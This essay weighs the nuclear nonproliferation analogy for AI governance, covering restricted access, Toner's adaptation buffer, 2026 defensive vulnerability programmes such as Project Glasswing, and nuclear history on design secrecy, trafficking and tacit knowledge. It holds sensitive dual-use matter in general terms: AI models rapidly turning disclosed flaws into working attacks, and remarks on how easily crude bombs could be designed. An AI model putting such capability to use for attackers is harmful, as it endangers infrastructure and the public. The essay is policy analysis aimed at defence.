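The second difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and they consider weapons the most important use of fission in world politics. Most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and many military uses, such as planning maintenance, do not involve a weapon. Tight restrictions on AI would therefore deprive society of far more than restrictions on plutonium do.

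They add that AI is only one of several things that can help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction. Having more people with physics doctorates is another, they write, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". But governments do regulate some degrees. Britain vets many foreign applicants for postgraduate courses in sensitive subjects, and in 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work. The comparison also leaves out how slowly universities produce experts. A doctorate takes years, and its holder can advise only a few people at once, whereas a company can offer the same model to millions of customers on the day of its release.

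Governments can also control materials that have many legitimate uses. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the restrictions on chemical precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so officials have to ask who is buying them, how much and for what. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that researchers see the control of precursors under the Chemical Weapons Convention as a strong analogy for governing chips. Chemical controls are a better precedent for AI than uranium controls because most people use AI innocently, although suppliers can measure chemicals by weight, which is not possible with AI capabilities.

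Klyman and Piliero identify a more specific problem, the lack of a line between civil and military AI. They argue that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel. The United States therefore has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to prevent proliferation. In their account, the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. If it later starts enriching to bomb grade, everyone understands that it is seeking a weapon.

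No step comparable to uranium enrichment reveals a harmful use of AI. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists create new drug compounds but could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The model uses the same knowledge of chemistry in both cases, and nothing inside it switches from civil to military use.

The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear material is less sharp than they suggest. They describe the separation of plutonium as having no peaceful purpose, but Japan is building its plant at Rokkasho to recycle fuel for power reactors. Some research reactors and naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Enrichment is a continuous process, and by the time uranium is suitable for an ordinary power reactor, well over half of the work needed to bring it to bomb grade is already done. This is why governments have spent decades arguing over how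 much enrichment Iran should be allowed.

Although the line between civilian and military nuclear work is blurred, an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, whatever its owner intends. If the sample is 60% uranium-235, the owner will need to explain why. An AI company that receives a question about toxic compounds can see only the text, which either a pharmacologist or a poisoner might have written.

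Developers can respond by distinguishing between users. Morphine is chemically the same whether a patient or a drug dealer has it, so the law controls it according to who prescribed it, for whom and in what amount. Tiered access for trusted users applies the same idea to AI models. Some requests are also suspicious in themselves, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to make them. Klyman and Piliero are right that nobody can sort AI models into peaceful and dangerous kinds, but this shows only that controls have to depend on who the users are and what they request. Such controls are more intrusive and more prone to error than measuring uranium.

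### A bomb is a threshold, AI is a slope

The third difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is strategic value. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude, old-fashioned one transforms its position. They point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as evidence of how much governments care about whether a country acquires one. AI is more like the combustion engine or the aircraft carrier, whose value depends on how well it performs, so even a mediocre model gives a state some benefit, which grows as the model improves.

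This makes the success of AI controls hard to define. The success of nuclear controls is easily measured by the number of countries with the bomb. A government that restricts AI can't point to a comparable event it has prevented, and the states it shuts out still get much of the benefit from slightly weaker models. Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may spread as electricity and aviation did, changing economies and armies over a long period.

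Horowitz and Kahn allow for one exception. A breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, and AI would then have a threshold much like the bomb's. But they call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. Others take the possibility more seriously. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence to the birth of nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues base their whole theory of deterrence on that possibility.

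The case for restricting access to today's models does not depend on superintelligence, because a technology whose value rises gradually can still have thresholds for particular tasks. For example, a group might fail to produce a pathogen because it cannot solve one laboratory problem. Models may improve smoothly, but what matters for this group is whether it can use a model good enough to solve that problem. Until it can, keeping such models away from the group prevents the attack. Once a freely available model can solve the problem, restricting more advanced models no longer stops the group from completing that task, though it may still prevent harder ones.

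If more capable AI always brings further advantages, as Klyman and Piliero believe, restrictions can even favour the side that imposes them, because defenders who get each new model first can keep a useful lead over attackers who are catching up. A country that acquires nuclear weapons late, however, gains most of their deterrent value as soon as it has a few. Delaying attackers may therefore be more useful in AI than Horowitz and Kahn's comparison implies, as long as defenders use the time.

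### Private companies and public release

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have controlled them ever since, whereas most AI developers are private companies. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, several participants complained about Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, because the US government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage it through central secrecy.

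An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of the leading AI companies, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon kills when its owner decides to use it, whereas a model does most of its damage after release, through users the chief executive has never met. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which two writers see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public.

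This is a good reason to distrust comparisons with the command of nuclear forces, but a weaker objection to controlling access. Private companies own most American power reactors, but the government still decides who may run one. Public release is also reversible as long as the model is hosted.

Gibbons worries that too few people make the decisions, while Klyman and Piliero think AI is spread among too many companies and countries to control. Both can be right, because a handful of companies develop the most advanced models and many more can produce slightly less advanced ones. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download. A control that depends on a few chief executives can cover the newest abilities, but it becomes less effective as others reproduce them.

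### What the critics would do instead

All of these critics still want AI to be governed. Horowitz and Kahn would work through the bodies that already regulate each field where people use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. The institutions they see as models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. They believe that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from this more practical work.

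Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can sometimes agree to limit how they use a technology even when none of them can contain it, so they would concentrate on norms of conduct. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, though both countries kept the ability to do so. Klyman and Piliero want a similar pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They would also have governments notify each other of large training runs and dangerous AI incidents, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with dangerous naval manoeuvres under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their developers. Developers would have to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before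 selling them, much as biologists do for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

The roundtable participants also preferred small steps, such as shared definitions and voluntary commitments, to a new international institution. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

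Norms between governments do not directly stop terrorists, because a cult planning a massacre would not sign a pledge or keep one it had signed. Norms can help indirectly if they lead governments to make their companies more careful, but the companies still need some way to avoid giving dangerous help to people who would misuse it.

The sector bodies that Horowitz and Kahn admire rely on such means. A drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine, and patients need a prescription for many of those it approves. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted security standards in the 1970s, after a wave of hijackings, and these include passenger screening. Airlines are mostly commercial businesses, almost all their customers are harmless, and hijackers need no scarce material. Governments still found it worthwhile to screen every passenger.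 Someone could accept all of Horowitz and Kahn's objections to the nuclear comparison and still support identity checks and filters for hosted models.

Klyman and Piliero give the example of permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without authorisation from using a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union. These locks protect an existing weapon from the wrong user without making uranium scarcer, and a host tries to do something similar with a model. Each superpower benefited when the other had good locks, and Klyman and Piliero hope that the United States and China will likewise share safety technology for AI.

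Gibbons concludes that the US government needs "space and time" to address the threats from advanced AI. Temporarily restricting access is one way to provide them.

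## The case for using restricted access to buy time

A temporary restriction is most useful if somebody prepares before it ends. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, centred her April 2025 proposal for AI policy, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, on that preparation. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, she thinks that sufficiently advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would certainly try, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects their conclusion that governments must keep capable models away from such people indefinitely, because she expects that attempt to fail and to damage freedom.

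### Why an old model stays dangerous

The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular older model falls quickly. Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever is most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI can keep watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters, however good their models become. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid.

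Preventing AI from helping someone make a weapon means restricting a fixed level of capability, because the weapon does not become harder to make as models improve. A model that could guide a novice through engineering smallpox would be just as dangerous ten years later, when it was far behind the frontier and many thousands of people could afford to run it. A measure that limits access to frontier capabilities may not limit access to a fixed level of capability. Toner thinks export controls on chips could limit how many developers can build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight in a basement.

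She illustrates the problem with uranium. Suppose engineers kept finding ways to make a bomb from less uranium, enriched to a lower level. At first governments could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants, much as they do now. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen. Soil contains about 3 grams of uranium per tonne. The top metre of a hectare weighs some 15,000 tonnes, so it holds about 45 kg of uranium, including roughly 0.3 kg of uranium-235. If someone could extract all of it, they would need nearly 80 hectares, the size of a farm, to collect the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. If the amount needed for a bomb halved every year, 2.4 hectares would be enough after five years, and about 760 square metres, the size of a large garden, after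 ten. Inspectors would then have to watch much of the population, and they would still miss people.

Bombs have not developed in this way, but Toner thinks AI has, since a laptop with a good gaming chip can often do what took a world-class cluster a couple of years earlier. The comparison is looser for a pathogen, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, and cheaper models do not lower the cost of those as much. Even in Toner's imaginary world, governments could monitor the other parts of the bomb instead of the soil, and much of what she recommends for AI follows the same logic.

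### The adaptation buffer

"Adaptation buffer" is Toner's term for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

With a good forecast, the buffer can start before the capability has fully arrived. AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool, it reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

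Delaying open release gives defenders more time after a capability first appears. Toner approves of companies keeping their newest models private while comparable open-weight models follow months or years later. If trials give six months' warning before the first model and an open-weight equivalent appears 18 months after it, defenders have two years. She is also open to chip tracking, security for model weights and model safeguards, as long as nobody expects them to work forever.

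For cyber defence, Toner suggests teaching the operators of power and water systems what attacks to expect and helping them change their practices. Developers would build the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers gained those abilities, and governments would plan how the economy could recover from a major attack. For biological defence, her suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and medicines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

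Some people argue that defenders need no such programme, because whoever has the newest model can use it to stop attacks that rely on older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases and counts it as one part of using the buffer. But a water company with no security staff gains little from even an excellent list of its own weaknesses.

She does not promise that the strategy will succeed. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and infrastructure companies might be extremely hard to reform. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". She also does not think the argument applies to the danger that people lose control of AI itself, because societies have long experience of adapting to the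 misuse of tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than people.

Toner's disagreement with advocates of nonproliferation is often smaller than it looks. She reports that when she presses them, many want to delay open releases by only a year or two. However, she reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to delay them indefinitely.

### Defending the places that attackers would strike

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have even less confidence in restricting access than Toner does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They object that nonproliferation concentrates power in the few organisations allowed to have the best models.

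They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier, an argument they develop in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail everywhere at once, and a country that had relied on it would have no other defense ready.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put defences at the point of attack. When teenagers were bringing down leading shopping sites in the early years of the internet, companies made browsers and operating systems safer, distributed fixes faster, and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Some of the best tools for finding flaws have been free to download for years, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders benefited more from these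 tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to acquire, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

In practice Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly close to Toner. They accept that restricting access may help for a short time, and that testing models before release could give defenders a chance to prepare. But Toner would deliberately lengthen the delay, and they worry about the controls this would require. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to control open-weight models, then hosted ones, and perhaps the movements of researchers. It would face the same demands with the next powerful technology. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some.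 It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The two proposals also differ in how much they depend on prediction. Under Toner's proposal, defenders need forecasts of which danger is coming and roughly when. Kapoor and Narayanan can recommend work such as securing a hospital's network without a forecast, because it makes the hospital safer whatever the next model can do.

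Advocates of resilience acknowledge a weakness in their approach. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they consider the US government bad at all three. This incompetence makes restriction tempting, because a president can restrict a company almost alone, but it could also cause efforts to build resilience to fail.

### How defenders used the time in 2026

A year after Toner's essay, Anthropic tried something close to what she had described. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month most of them had each found hundreds of serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), citing Anthropic's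 survey of some of its partners, puts the total for April to July at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds. Both figures count flaws found, which must still be fixed before anyone is protected.

Organisations that own their code could fix flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times the usual number of patches.

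Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists on open-source security, preserves the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November counts.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
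|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still without a patch, although many of those will turn out not to need one. The pace is limited by a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws. Outside experts had checked only 1,862 of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. The company sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check, so volunteers often have to work out whether a flaw is real before they can write and test a correction. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

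The reports also vary in quality. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

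Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is the project's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, including 15 added since September. Garrity took these numbers from a public ledger that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. The patch count on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months, so the work was probably slow rather than stalled.

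Garrity's count of duplicates is more worrying for anyone who hopes to use a buffer. The ledger listed two in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity had warned that the longer a flaw waits for review, the more likely it is that someone else, possibly an attacker, will find it first. So far attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That low count could mean that the fixes came in time or that most of the flaws were of little use to criminals.

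It is also uncertain how much of this work depended on holding the model back. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers could have used another model, and the restriction gave defenders no head start. Some of Anthropic's own figures support him, since customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The restriction probably gave defenders a real head start over attackers who would use the model to carry out attacks, and a smaller one over those who would use it to find flaws.

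OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that since March people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed in the company's Codex Security tool, and that an automatic check had classed over 500,000 as fixed. These totals show little about what restricted access achieved, because the tool came out before Daybreak and the totals do not separate serious flaws from minor ones.

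Daybreak's open-source work is smaller and easier to judge. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it and help write the patches. By June they had completed dozens of patches across 19 projects, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). The clearest case of a patch arriving just ahead of people ready to exploit the flaw was in Firefox. OpenAI found a flaw that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers demonstrate attacks for prizes. Five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, which suggests that several of them had found the same flaw independently.

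A patch protects only those who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so defenders need to install each patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. The Atlantic Council cites a report by Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. OpenAI put more than 250 people on its own defences and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* acknowledges a gap between the patches its engineers had approved and the fixes running on its systems. That gap will be wider at organisations with few technical staff, such as a hospital with two technicians.

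The time for closing such gaps may be short. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic was then admitting about 150 more organisations to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) likewise said the time to prepare was shrinking, while the company was still disclosing more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system.

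Defenders used the time, but the best-staffed organisations used it best. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They would extend the same help to schools, small businesses and local agencies that cannot defend themselves now.

### Biological defence is slower

A software company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested in people, manufactured and injected into each person. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, yet almost eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and Britain's authorisation of a vaccine that December. Researchers have pursued a universal flu vaccine for decades. A buffer of a year or two might be enough time for such a project to complete its early trials.

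Other biological defences take less time than new medicines. A government can buy masks and set up wastewater monitoring within a couple of years, and both could help against a pathogen nobody had predicted. Companies can start checking orders for dangerous DNA even sooner. If restricted access gives only a short delay, a sensible plan would start with these measures and treat new medicines as a longer project.

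Even when there is enough time, people may not use it. The United States handed out much of its national stockpile of respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived a decade later. By Toner's reckoning, the buffer for AI models that help novices with known pathogens had begun by April 2025, so at least 20 months of it had passed by December 2026.

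### When no defence is affordable

Toner's strategy works only if a defence exists and somebody can pay for it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this for engineered pathogens and critical infrastructure, where they think attackers have the advantage. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender may have to protect an entire population. If the defence costs more than any government will spend, the country is no safer when the buffer ends than when it began. On this view, governments should keep the capability scarce for as long as they can.

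Suppose, using invented numbers, that once a capability is widely available, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% a year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Delaying wide access by two years leaves 18 years of exposure and lowers the 20-year chance only to about 30%. If defenders also use the delay to halve the annual risk, the 20-year chance falls to about 17%.

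A short delay is therefore useful mainly when defenders take advantage of it. For an attack with no affordable defence, only a very long restriction would lower the risk much, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want one. But that restriction will still fail if the cost of matching a dangerous model falls as quickly as Toner expects. Even then, governments would have reason to delay the failure, because terrorists could not use the capability in the meantime.

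## Did scarce material or guarded secrets keep nuclear weapons from spreading?

Supporters and critics of the nuclear comparison mostly agree that so few countries have the bomb because fissile material is scarce, while the knowledge of how to use it leaked decades ago. If that is the whole explanation, nuclear history offers little support for restricting what an AI model will explain, because such restrictions limit access to knowledge, not material. It offers more support if secrecy and skill also slowed the bomb's spread.

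### Bomb designs from public sources

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without using classified information. Four countries had tested a bomb by then. American officials called the unknown next one the "Nth country", and Livermore wanted to know how far such a country could get in designing a weapon from published sources alone.

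The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government will release about the Nth Country Experiment. The physicists David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined a year later. They could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the weapons experts who supervised them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed whether the physicists were on the right track.

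Livermore expected the project to take a year, but it took nearly three. In a State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton told colleagues that the three men had reached a workable design while working part-time. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who helped run the experiment, told the three men that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

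Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment tested only the design. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since Livermore had picked these three from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. On the other hand, they chose the harder of two approaches partly because they found it more interesting, and two reviewers pointed out that a real government would care more about quick results. The three physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike those of the Manhattan Project.

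Their cost estimate supports the view that the material is harder to produce than the design. The reactor and processing plants needed to produce 50 kg of plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. By comparison, designing the weapon had taken about three person-years.

Some students have got part of the way with even less. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper for a course with the physicist Freeman Dyson, using only unclassified documents. Dyson gave him an A and later wrote that the design alarmed him less than how easily a student had collected the information. Phillips said that a Pakistani official had asked him for a copy. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* mentions reports of "roughly feasible" designs by undergraduates at both Princeton and MIT. These designs are weaker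 evidence than the Livermore experiment because no weapons laboratory has publicly said whether they would have worked.

### Secret from birth

The US Atomic Energy Act still makes nearly all information about nuclear weapon design "restricted data", whoever produces it, until the government decides otherwise. Lawyers call this rule "born secret" or "born classified". The Livermore physicists needed security clearances to read public literature because the law would classify anything they designed as soon as they wrote it down.

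The rule's best-known test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that it made no difference that he had produced the information himself. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, it said that Congress wanted new information kept confidential until officials could assess its importance. By that reasoning, a weapon design that an AI model produced independently would presumably be secret too.

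Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March 1979. On 28 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he replaced it with an injunction, a rare case of an American court forbidding publication in advance. On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that set out much of the same material. The Justice Department gave up trying to suppress the material the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, records the department's stated reason, which was that the newspaper had already published restricted data. The injunction against the magazine no longer served a purpose, and no higher court ever decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional when it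 applies to a private citizen's own work.

The lawsuit probably did more to spread the information than the article alone would have. MacKenzie writes that it drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. It also turned collecting facts about the hydrogen bomb into a cause for civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs. Officials had declassified the report by mistake.

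No country or group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from any of this. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so a reader without fissile material could not build one from the article. Losing control of the secret did little harm because the government still controlled the fissile material.

### Loose material after the Soviet collapse

For a few years in the 1990s that control was in doubt. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how the Soviet Union's breakup left thousands of unsecured weapons, tonnes of unguarded fissile material and many unemployed weapons scientists. Under a 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the United States paid to secure or destroy the weapons and material and to give the scientists civilian work.

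The programme sometimes removed the material. In 1994 American teams packed about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, more than 20 significant quantities, at a factory in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. Kazakhstan had inherited the uranium and did not want it.

A theft near Moscow shows why the help was urgent. Over five months in 1992, an engineer at the Luch research institute carried out 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, in amounts so small that material accountancy can miss them. Police caught him only because they suspected him of stealing equipment. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that he had no buyer and was trying to find out whether a market existed. The uranium he took was at most 6% of a significant quantity. The court gave him three years' probation.

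Later cases look similar. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 countries report voluntarily, recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably were not, and the other 1,120 were undetermined. Only about 14% of incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved a few grams, and the last kilogram-scale seizure was in 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

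Countries reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but Nuclear News attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. The IAEA (2025) judged that three of the 147 incidents in 2024 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

Most of the traffickers were opportunists with little technical skill. In October 2026 Georgia's security service arrested a man who allegedly planned to sell uranium-238 to a foreigner for $700,000 (Reuters, *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale*, 2026). Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction, so buying it would not have brought the buyer any closer to a bomb.

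The IAEA's trafficking database includes only what governments notice and choose to report, so a competent smuggler might never appear in it. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded, and in the past decade it has seen a few cases that looked better organised. Still, more than 30 years of reports contain no sign of a group assembling enough material for a bomb. This fits the view that material was the main barrier for terrorists, and suggests that the barrier depended on constant work by guards and police.

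### How knowledge produced material

Material was a weaker barrier for governments, because a government can learn to make its own. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment firm. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

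Uranium ore is common, but highly enriched uranium is scarce, largely because few countries have the machines to make it and the knowledge to run them. Controlling the material has therefore partly meant guarding industrial secrets. Iran, for example, produced the enriched uranium that inspectors have not seen since June 2025 with centrifuges derived from A. Q. Khan's designs.

Carrigan similarly argues that even if governments cut off the supply of material completely, people with the right knowledge could make more. That is true of people backed by a state, but not of a terrorist cell.

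Khan's customers also needed much more than documents. Iran bought its first designs and parts in 1987 but did not begin enriching uranium until 2006. According to Carrigan, its engineers had the materials to make centrifuges, but many of the machines destroyed themselves because technicians were making a small assembly mistake that the engineers had not known to look for. It probably took the engineers weeks to work this out.

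Libya spent years buying equipment and never enriched a useful amount of uranium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used the complete system Khan reportedly offered, at least without depending on him for every skill. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. Officials could intercept the parts because the equipment had to travel by ship, but they could not intercept the designs Khan's network had already handed over.

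### The skill that documents leave out

Bomb-makers need some knowledge that written information does not capture. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from each other. Riding a bicycle is an example, since few riders could write instructions that would keep a beginner upright.

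Their main evidence is how badly experts underestimated the work. In 1942 the first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000. It grew partly because of a decision to purify plutonium there, but also because many tasks that had looked like simple engineering turned out to be hard. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised a colleague not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available.

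Countries that tried to copy the bomb also had trouble. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

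A lack of skill cannot explain all these delays. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Pakistan is a better test, because China reportedly gave it a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis concludes that the gift hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb. But he relies on press reports as evidence of the gift, and a government that wanted an arsenal would have needed its own enrichment plant anyway.

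Livermore's designers had enough material and, when the laboratory opened in 1952, access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test devices still failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower holding the device. The devices failed partly because the newcomers were trying unfamiliar designs, so the failures are better evidence of how hard it is to invent a weapon than of how hard it is to copy one.

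MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that a country could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if its designers retired without training successors, because later designers would have to reinvent much of what their predecessors knew. Dennis reports that the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers at the height of the Cold War, and that training one took roughly ten years. No country with a large arsenal has let this skill die out, so the claim remains untested.

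Designing a weapon on paper is different from building one that works, so the Livermore experiment with three beginners contradicts this less than it seems to. Frank, who praised the beginners' design, also said that technical understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints.

The argument from tacit knowledge is weakest for crude bombs. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. An air force wants a bomb that is safe to store, light enough to carry and certain to work. A terrorist group could do without most of that, so it would need less design skill.

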